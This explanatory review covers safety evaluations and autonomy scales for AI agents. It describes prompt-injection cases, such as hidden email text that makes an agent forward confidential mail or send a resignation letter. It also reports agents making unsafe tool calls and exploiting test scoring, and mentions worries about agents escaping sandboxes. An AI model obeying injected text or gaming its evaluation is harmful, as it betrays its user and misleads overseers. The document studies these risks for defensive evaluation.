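# Published safety evaluations of highly autonomous AI agents

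## What an AI agent, autonomy and a safety evaluation are

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only 4 of the 13 most autonomous AI agents in a survey of 30 products at the end of 2025 had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Researchers at Cambridge, MIT and several other institutions compiled the Index from what developers publish about their agents. An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model and tools to pursue a goal over several steps, acting on its environment. It might repair a program, fill in a web form or answer a customer's email. A safety test of the model inside an agent can miss what the agent does. An agent's autonomy is also separate from how powerful it is.

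### How an agent works

An AI agent is built around a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. The model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message on its own. The software around it, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, does that. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes the scaffold as the part that lets a model act as an agent.

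The model and the scaffold work in a loop. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a list of available tools. The model then produces either a reply to the user or a tool call, a short structured line that names one tool and fills in its settings. If the model produces a tool call, the scaffold checks that the agent has permission for it, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model replies to the user.

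Suppose a user asks an email agent to draft replies to any recent meeting requests. The model might first call a search tool to find mail from the past three days. The scaffold runs the search and returns twelve subject lines. One looks like a meeting request, so the model calls a tool to open the message, in which a supplier proposes Thursday at three. The model then checks the calendar, finds that Thursday afternoon is free, saves a draft accepting the time, and tells the user that one draft is waiting. Many scaffolds also have a memory, a store of notes that carries over between sessions, so the agent could consider a preference the user mentioned last month. Permissions determine which calls run immediately. A cautious developer might let the agent read and draft freely but make the scaffold stop and ask before sending any message.

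The scaffold measurably affects what the same model can do. *SWE-bench Pro* is a set of software problems that developers use to compare coding agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Researchers do not agree on where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set practical criteria for inclusion instead of proposing a new definition. A product had to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things there as well as view them. It also needed some generality, which excluded products that perform a single narrow function.

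### Capability, agency and autonomy

A capable agent does its tasks well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes capability from agency and autonomy, which people often confuse with it. The paper defines agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, where an "intention" is just the impetus for an action. In practice, an agent's tools limit its agency because they determine what it can affect. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design the agent to operate without the user's involvement.

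Their example is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can affect almost nothing, so its agency is low. But if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing thousands of sums that nobody checks, its autonomy is high. An agent with a web browser, a code editor and access to the user's files has far more agency, but it has less autonomy if it stops to ask for feedback before it goes on.

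The same holds for the email agent. Its developer can lower its agency by removing the tool that sends mail, or lower its autonomy by keeping the tool and requiring the user to approve each message. Neither change alters the model. This is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision and name the five levels of their scale after the user's role, from operator at the lowest to observer at the highest. They grant that capability influences autonomy, and the two do tend to increase together, since few people would let an unreliable agent manage their inbox unsupervised.

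The distinction matters for safety because an agent's tools set the limit on how much damage it can do, while its autonomy affects whether a person sees a bad action before it takes effect. The 13 agents in the opening figure are the ones that leave the user the least to do, which gives the user few chances to catch a mistake. They are not necessarily the most capable or the most dangerous agents.

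### What a safety evaluation measures

An evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies a scoring rule to its output. Anthropic calls each attempt at a test case a trial, and calls the complete record of the trial, including tool calls, the transcript. The outcome is separate from the transcript and is the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, a flight-booking agent can end by saying that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, and a test that scored only this final message would pass the agent.

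In a safety evaluation, the tester scores harm instead of success. The tester might ask the agent for help with a crime, or plant an attacker's instructions in a web page, and count the trials in which the agent does something forbidden. A sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the agent can reach or change, keeps a failed trial from hurting anyone. Some developers also run the finished product in a sandbox. According to Staufer and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent works on a hosted virtual computer whose terminal has limited network access.

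A single trial proves little, because a model's output varies from run to run. If an agent succeeds at a task 75% of the time, the chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Anthropic uses this calculation to show why reliability is harder to reach than occasional success. Where one failure is enough to do the damage, even a rare failure becomes likely over many attempts. If an agent resists an attack 99 times in 100 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A published failure rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many attempts the attacker had.

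### Why a test of the model does not settle the safety of the agent

One might expect a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation to refuse them when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, checked this on five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They posed each harmful request once as plain chat and again with tools such as a wire transfer or a patient-record lookup. Then they took only the requests that the model had refused in chat and measured what share of those led to an unsafe tool call:

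conditioned divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, refused about 292 of 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on about 67 of those 292, or 23%. Across the five models, this share ranged from 10% to 52%. Command R 7B had the lowest share, but it rarely used tools, and whenever it did call one on a harmful request, the call was unsafe. Some of the gap between chat and tool use may come from wording, since the tool versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions did not. The models are also fairly small.

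Larger models show the problem too. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools and sensitive data. In one run, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query clinical data and export a document. Such outright contradictions were a small share of the 17,420 runs, though 219 of them occurred under a system prompt that told the model to check authorisation before every call. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found a smaller shift on harmful requests that combine images and text. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of the time without tools and 18.1% with them.

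Cartagena and Teixeira found that the system prompt strongly affected how often models made forbidden tool calls. Across three versions of the prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points in the most robust model and by 57 in the most sensitive one. Anthropic similarly reports in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than when accessed directly with no system prompt. Whoever builds the agent writes the system prompt, so a company that puts its own scaffold around another developer's model cannot assume that the developer's results carry over.

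By contrast, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found that two of the three kinds of scaffold it tested lowered the average safety score by less than one point. It ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside each scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The third scaffold, which splits a question among several model calls and merges the answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Part of that drop came from a change in the test itself, because the scaffold often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The benchmarks cover bias, flattery, truthfulness and needless refusal, so they measure what a model answers and provide little evidence about whether an agent will send money or hand over a file. Some models' scores changed much more than the averages. On the flattery benchmark, the question-splitting scaffold lowered Opus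 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, which is a more careful and better supported claim than saying that scaffolds make models unsafe.

### One model in a chat window and in a logged-in browser

In a plain chat window, a user can paste in an email and ask a model for a reply. The reply may be rude, false or indiscreet, but nothing happens until the user reads it and decides to send it. If the same model controls a browser where the user is logged in to an email account, it can open the inbox, read every message and send replies under the user's name.

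The second setting makes a new kind of attack worthwhile. Prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows the attacker instead of the user. In Anthropic's example, the user makes the request described earlier, to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background, which the user cannot see but the model receives. The text is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. If the attack succeeds, the agent does this before drafting any replies. In the chat window, the same hidden text could at worst spoil the answer, because the model there cannot search an inbox or forward emails.

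Attacks can also have aims other than stealing data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company's automated attacker found in tests of Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. The attacker planted an email with hidden instructions in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out where they can, and it designs the agent to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email. A test that asks the model on its own for harmful text would miss both attacks, because neither user asked for anything harmful.

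The measured success rate of prompt injections depends heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, injections failed every time in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the choice of model. In tests of its Chrome extension, Anthropic measured a success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.9% against the weaker Sonnet 4.5 with improved safeguards.

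These rates have since fallen. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. This result applies to Opus 5 in that software, and another company's browser agent could run on Opus 5 without the same protections.

### From model cards to system cards

Developers publish results like these mainly in system cards, which report an AI system's tests, risks and safeguards at its release. The practice goes back to the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed as a one- or two-page record of a trained model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. The paper's worked examples were a smile detector and a toxic comment detector. By 2022, a proposal on automated decisions in public policy, cited by Staufer and colleagues, used the term "system card".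 The documents have since grown far beyond two pages. Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8* puts that model's system card at 244 pages.

Many system cards still describe a model, although the distinction between model and agent cards has become less clear. One of Anthropic's recent cards has a chapter on agentic safety, with separate prompt injection tests for coding, computer use and browser use. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* explains that an agent-specific system card describes the deployed agent, including its level of autonomy, behaviour and real-world risks. Leon Staufer, who led the Index, complains there that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model.

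### Unpublished tests and missing tests

The Index records only what developers have made public, and a developer can test an agent extensively without publishing anything about it. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they saw no public information, and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist. They acknowledge that their method may miss internal evaluations. So anywhere from zero to nine of the 13 agents in the opening figure could have had no safety evaluation.

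Some developers disclose that a test took place and little else. HubSpot, which sells business software, had the security firm PacketLabs try to break into its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. OpenAI's Atlas is also not among the four agents with a published evaluation. OpenAI describes training an automated attacker against Atlas, finding new attacks and retraining the agent to resist them, but it does not give the share of attacks that succeeded before or after the retraining.

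## Definitions: autonomy levels based on the user's role

The AI Agent Index rates the autonomy of the products it covers on a five-level scale by Feng and colleagues, which defines each level by the user's role. The user is whoever makes the initial request. This is usually a person, but it can be another AI agent, as when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent. The user's role ranges from running the work at the lowest level to watching it at the highest.

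| Level and user's role | Who plans | When the agent turns to the user | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | Before it takes any action | Run the whole job and call on the agent for parts of it |
| L2, collaborator | User and agent together | Often, to share progress and problems | Edit the plan and the agent's work, or take over at any point |
| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | For expertise, preferences and direction | Comment, pause the agent and request changes |
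| L4, approver | The agent | Only for blockers and consequential actions | Approve, refuse, supply what is missing, set approval rules beforehand |
| L5, observer | The agent | Never | Read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch |

### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues compare the levels by keeping everything except autonomy fixed. Their example agent runs on a frontier model that can operate a computer. It has tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and it shares the user's machine. The user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

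At L1, the user breaks this request into steps and does most of them. The agent suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers code completions once the user starts analysing data. The user makes the judgements, such as which sources to trust.

An L2 agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly. In the example, the user gives the agent the reading and summarising but keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis, and the two work in parallel. When the agent runs into a paywall, it reports the problem and the user decides to skip the article. If the agent starts looping or inventing references, the user can take over its work immediately.

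At L3 the agent leads. For example, it might propose to review the literature, form research questions and then look for data to answer them. If the user wants to see the questions before deciding about data, they have to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. An L2 user would delete the data step themselves. Later the agent asks which areas of the literature deserve a closer look. The L3 user can pause the agent or have it redo a step, but may have no way to take over.

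The L4 agent shows its plan and starts work without waiting for comments. The user can choose beforehand which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent picks its own sources and datasets and skips articles it cannot open. It stops when an analysis tool requires an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another. If the user has no key, the agent changes the analysis to avoid the tool.

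At L5 the user sends the request and receives a finished report with code analysis and figures. If the agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying to get past it or changes its approach.

### The boundaries on either side of L4

An L3 agent consults the user even when it could carry on alone, because it is designed to draw on the user's expertise and preferences. An L4 agent contacts the user only when it cannot or should not continue, either because it has hit a blocker it cannot resolve, such as a failure or a missing password, or because it is about to do something consequential. Feng and colleagues use the format of a final report as an example. The L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while the L4 agent has already chosen a bullet-pointed document and asks for confirmation. The example is a little awkward, since few people would call the choice of bullet points consequential,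 but it shows that an L3 agent asks open questions, whereas an L4 agent asks for confirmation or one missing item.

The boundary between L4 and L5 depends on whether the user has any way to take part. An agent that finishes a task without asking the user anything is still L4 if it would have stopped to ask for something it needed, such as an API key. At L5, the user cannot provide input or change the agent's course, and can only read the logs or shut the agent down.

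Not all later papers use this strict definition. Staufer and colleagues keep it in the Index, where L5 means that the user has no means of involvement. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes an L5 agent as one that a person monitors and can interrupt. An agent that never asks for anything but accepts a correction typed halfway through the job is L5 under this second definition, but it fits no level well under the strict one, because the user can intervene yet the agent never seeks approval. Two careful reviewers could therefore rate the same product differently, so a count of L5 agents is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

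### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng and colleagues claim that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Their example cannot prove this, because they wrote the agent's behaviour at each level themselves. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from deployed systems. It describes how the oil company ExxonMobil rates each of its agent systems separately on what it can do and what the company allows it to do.

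One of these systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a person approves the consequential repairs because a bad one can corrupt the data that other systems use. The second system answers engineers' questions about oil field operations. It could carry out tasks itself, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed down a well. Both systems run one level below their capability rating. These cases show that autonomy can be set separately from capability in practice, but not how common this is, since the company picked them itself.

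How far an agent's autonomy can be separated from its capability depends on what makes it pause. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which stops the work at a fixed step every time, from an escalation, in which the agent decides that it needs a person. A checkpoint is entirely a design decision, because the developer builds it into the workflow and it stops the agent however capable the model is. An escalation also depends on capability, because it works only if the agent can recognize when it can't handle the task alone.

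On Reuth Mirsky's scale, an agent reaches the third level only if it can recognise that a situation exceeds its competence and hand over control. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files, but they could not reliably do this. A developer might design such an agent as L4 and still find that it takes consequential actions without asking, because it does not recognise them as consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for L4. The level a developer intends can therefore differ from the level a user experiences.

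With a more capable model, an agent may also need help less often because it hits fewer blockers. An L4 agent might go from interrupting its user every few minutes to once a day without any change in its design. Improved performance can also persuade people to change the design. Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible office. Its designers considered having an expert approve every email. As the system's accuracy improved, they decided to raise its autonomy level by leaving that step out and sending only low-confidence cases to an expert.

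Feng and colleagues propose measuring autonomy with assisted evaluation, which assigns a level according to how little help an agent needs to succeed, so the level is sensitive to the agent's capability. Their claim that autonomy is separate from capability therefore holds best for what an agent may do without asking. It is much weaker as a prediction of how often the agent will ask.

Part of the disagreement is over what "autonomy" means. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also treats it as a capacity. If autonomy is a capacity, a better model can increase it even if no one decides to, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect advanced reasoning to have this effect. Both meanings matter for a safety evaluation because the tester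 needs to know which actions the agent is allowed to take alone and which it is able to.

### What other scales measure

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe an agent by four properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the first. Efficacy is the agent's power to affect its environment, weighted by how much that environment matters. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to goals that the agent must break into many competing subgoals, and at the top to goals it generates itself. Generality is the range of tasks that the agent can handle. They apply the scheme to four systems:

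| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

An autonomy level doesn't measure what a system can affect. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score. But AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, while Claude with tools can operate a computer, so a safety test suited to one would be useless for the other.

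Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score efficacy by combining the size of an agent's effects with the type of environment. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. One with limited powers scores 1 in a simulation, 2 where it acts through people and 3 in the physical world. Software agents fit these categories badly. For example, an agent that transfers money by calling a bank's software neither touches a physical object nor acts through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that their matrix needs refinement.

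Scales like these are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The best-known descendant is the scale of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International, which has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3, the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At Level 4, the car needs no driver under those conditions, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

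The SAE level numbers do not carry over to AI agents. A Level 4 car needs nobody's approval while it stays within its conditions, whereas the user's role with an L4 agent is to give approval. The SAE levels also specify where the automation applies, which Feng and colleagues' levels do not. L4 might be appropriate for an agent when it sorts invoices, and L1 when it pays them. The SAE scale does not need to cover the kind of task or the stakes, because every car has the same task and any car can kill someone, but agents vary greatly in both.

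Feng and colleagues' scale is the most specific about the user's controls, so a reviewer can check whether a product lets its user edit the plan, take over, send a comment or refuse an action. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's middle level requires only that the agent rely on someone's input for critical decisions, without specifying how that person gives it.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

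Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model produces text that doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that the developer wrote. At the third, it chooses which tool to run and with what settings, and at the fourth, whether to continue to another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argue that risk grows as each level transfers more control from people to the system.

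They support this by examining how more autonomy affects each of 14 values, from accuracy to truthfulness. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance can help its user with more things, and an accurate one can save more time. But they find that more autonomy also increases the risks to privacy, security and safety. On the lower four levels, the developer still controls what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open security holes that its developer didn't foresee, and might override human control altogether. They see no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control.

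A historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

Mitchell and colleagues based their claim that risk rises with autonomy on published descriptions of agents, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified plausible ways for harm to occur but did not measure how often it occurs, so the claim is a considered judgement. It may also have exceptions. Feng and colleagues point out that a user who finds the material too complex to understand may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone.

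"Fully autonomous" here also means something different from L5. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the ability to write and run code beyond predefined constraints, whatever the user's role. A coding agent with that ability would count even if its user had to approve the finished work. The background calculator from the previous section would not count, because it writes no code, but it could be L5 if nobody had a way to intervene. Accepting Mitchell and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't commit someone to banning every L5 agent.

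Feng and colleagues write that the risks of L5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors compound over many steps when nobody can correct them. Their main exception is a closed environment, such as a simulation or a sandbox. One of their two examples of an L5 system is Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, so any damage from a serious mistake stays in the game.

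Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend. They don't consider containment sufficient alone, and note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping from closed environments.

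The two sides are closer than the title of Mitchell and colleagues' paper suggests. An agent that cannot act outside a sandbox still operates within predefined constraints, so it falls outside their definition of full autonomy as long as the sandbox holds. But the closed-environment defence does not apply to an agent that works in a user's real inbox or bank account, so such a product needs another justification for L5, such as strict limits on its tools. Safin and Balta give the example of an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard but cannot change any official record. It can still mislead its readers, but they have a chance to catch the error before acting on it.

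### What a level leaves out

One product can operate at several levels. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype for mine dispatchers with three settings, in which the agent suggests actions, acts after approval, or acts alone within a pre-authorised set of reversible actions. Operators can choose a setting for each type of situation and each agent. Safin and Balta's document system runs at L5 on items where its confidence is high and at L4 on items where it is low. A single rating for either system would have to be a maximum, a default or an average. Feng and colleagues choose the maximum for the autonomy certificates they propose, but a maximum doesn't show how people usually run the product.

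An average level would be hard to interpret, because the levels are ordinal and rank agents without defining how far apart they are. The user may lose the ability to take over the work between L2 and L3, and loses every means of influencing the agent except shutting it down between L4 and L5. Nobody has shown that these steps are equal, so an L4 agent cannot be called "twice as autonomous" as an L2 agent.

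Agents at the same level can also differ in ways that affect safety. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model about the failure of civilian control, separates autonomy into task duration, the range of available actions, the openness of the environment, delegated authority and the ability to create subagents. It generally avoids assigning a single level because the risk comes from combinations of these factors. An agent that works for ten minutes in one folder and one that works for a week across a company's systems, creating subagents as it goes, can both be L4. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so an L4 agent can have an approver without any person seeing what it does.

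For a safety evaluation, the most serious omission is the harm an action can do. Zheng and colleagues criticise the scale for offering no systematic way to assess the consequences of giving an agent a particular level of autonomy. They contrast a coding agent whose changes a programmer can reverse with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. A person may supervise both equally closely but can undo only the coding agent's mistakes. Safin and Balta therefore add a second scale for what an agent can reach and change, ranging from agents that only work on text they receive to agents that make payments or final submissions. A user's approval does not make a payment easier to reverse, since that depends on the payment system.

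Feng and colleagues give an example in which judging risk by an agent's autonomy level would be misleading. A developer might test whether agents can earn money on their own, an ability that some companies' safety policies treat as a warning sign. An L5 agent succeeds, while an L4 agent fails because it stops for an approval that never comes. If one click from a user would let the L4 agent continue, the two agents pose similar risks, even though the L4 agent looks safer in the test results.

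## Code inspection and task tests of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define their levels of autonomy by what the user can do while an agent works. To assess this for a particular product, a reviewer can read the agent's code to see what its developer set it up to do, and test it on tasks to see how much help it needs. Researchers have also used the length of tasks an AI system can complete as a sign of its autonomy, although task length mainly measures capability.

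### Reading the agent's code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, scored agents by reading the scaffold's source code, without running the agents. They built a scoring scheme with five attributes around AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for systems in which agents talk to each other and use tools. Actions and environment concern impact, meaning what the agent can do and what it can reach. Orchestration, human-in-the-loop and observability concern oversight, meaning how far people can direct the agent and see what it is doing. Three researchers rated ten applications built on AutoGen.

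| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only (0) | Preconfigured tools (2) | Runs any code (8) |
| Environment | Container with limited access (1) | Docker container (2) | The host machine and the internet (7) |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions (2) | Flexible, with a limit on rounds (5) | No limit (3) |
| Human-in-the-loop | Always consults the user (2) | Consults the user about when to stop (1) | Never consults the user (7) |
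| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user (5) | Logs (5) | No logs (0) |

A Docker container is a kind of sandbox. Code inside it cannot directly alter the machine it runs on, but can reach the internet by default.

Most ratings depend on one or two settings in the code. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values (always, terminate and never), which correspond to the three categories in the table. For some attributes, a missing setting counts as high autonomy. An application gets the highest rating for actions if its developer never turned code execution off, and the highest for orchestration if the developer set no limit on rounds. AutoGen's defaults therefore strongly influence the results, and Cihon and colleagues found that developers mostly kept them. One exception was Composio, whose code consistently overrode the default and ran outside the container. A framework's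 developers can thus affect the autonomy of many products built on it.

The sample cannot show how common these settings are among agents in general, because it consists of the five most popular GitHub applications that depend on AutoGen and five others that the researchers picked as significant. Cihon and colleagues write that no application scored low for autonomy on observability, but their table puts five in that category and none in the highest. The table is probably right, because it fits their explanation that open-source developers value transparency and so keep logs.

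The three raters agreed fairly well overall. Cihon and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.64 overall, highest for orchestration (0.67) and lowest for actions (0.30). The low agreement on actions matters because an agent's actions determine so much of the harm it can do. Raters found actions hard to judge because developers can add custom tools or bring in other frameworks. The score is also low partly because of how kappa is calculated. When eight of ten applications belong in one category, raters would often agree by chance, so a few disagreements lower kappa a lot. If raters used the categories in about the same proportions as the final ratings, a kappa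 of 0.30 would mean that two raters agreed about 78% of the time.

### What the code leaves out

Code inspection is cheap, and it cannot cause harm because nobody has to run the agent. Developers can use it before release, and Cihon and colleagues hope to extend it to all open-source AutoGen applications by having AI grade them. But it requires the source code, so reviewers can inspect a proprietary agent only if its developer grants access.

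A setting can also be misleading about how an agent behaves when it runs. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has also given it an automatic reply, it may carry on after a delay when nobody answers. In other systems, one subagent interacts with a person while the others work without human input. GraphRAG, which answers questions about data, and Dream Team, a software development system, are both set up this way, yet GraphRAG got the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and Dream Team got the highest.

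Even a correct rating may miss important differences. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information. The answer may depend on what the agent does between approvals, which the setting does not record. The code also cannot show how a particular model will respond to an unexpected obstacle, or how the agent's actions will change its surroundings and so affect what it does next.

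### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent. They propose an assisted evaluation, in which a standby user helps the agent when it asks. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a set of tasks and a threshold T, such as the share of tasks that the agent must complete.
2. Run the agent with no help. If it reaches T, rate it L5.
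3. If it falls short, run it again with the help that an L4 user would give, such as approvals and refusals, and keep a record of everything the user does.
4. If it still falls short, add the feedback and advice of an L3 user, and continue down to L2 and L1 if necessary.
5. Stop at the first round in which the agent reaches T, and use the record of the user's involvement to assign the level.

An L1 rating takes five rounds. To save effort, the tester can start at the agent's expected level, then reduce the help if it succeeds or increase it if it fails. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as a sketch and do not report running it on any agent.

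Suppose a tester evaluates an agent that books business travel and sets T at 80%. These pass rates are invented:

| Round | Help from the user | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46% |
| 2 | Approvals, refusals and missing passwords | 68% |
| 3 | The same, plus advice and preferences | 83% |

The agent first passes in round 3, so its level is L3. With T at 65%, the same results would have made it L4, and with T at 45%, L5. Harder trips would lower the pass rates and probably the level too. Feng and colleagues do not fix a value for T, so two testers would have to agree on the threshold and the tasks before they could compare results.

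A deeper problem is that the test measures the help an agent needs, while the levels depend on the user involvement its design allows. A travel-booking agent might ask which hotel the user prefers, wait a minute and then pick one itself. If the user can comment on its plan or pause it at any time, it is L3 by design. But if it chooses good hotels, it passes the first round without help and is rated L5. A poor booking agent that accepts no user input is L5 by design. If it fails the first round, the tester cannot give it the help the next round requires, so the procedure produces no level.

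Feng and colleagues introduce the test as a measure of how much involvement an agent requests, but their procedure searches for the smallest amount the agent needs to succeed. A tester could separate the two by recording every request, including those the agent turned out not to need, and by checking what the interface lets the user do. Knowing the minimum still helps a company judge how far it can reduce supervision before the work suffers, but not whether doing so is safe. An agent that books the right flight and sends the traveller's passport number to a stranger has completed the task, unless the tester's definition of success rules that out.

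### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates with new measurements, defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all have clear success criteria that a computer can check.

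METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

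Next, METR connects a model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them where necessary. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b determines how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is one half. For a hypothetical agent with h at two hours and b at 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour ones.

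The curve is an average over tasks that vary greatly. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most unsupervised work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon but not a 99% one, which would require many more very short tasks and could change greatly if a few tasks were broken.

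### The figures in late 2026

As of mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured on its software tasks was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their human completion times are guesses. METR (2026) had acknowledged in January that it needed harder tasks. Once an agent solves nearly everything in the suite, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

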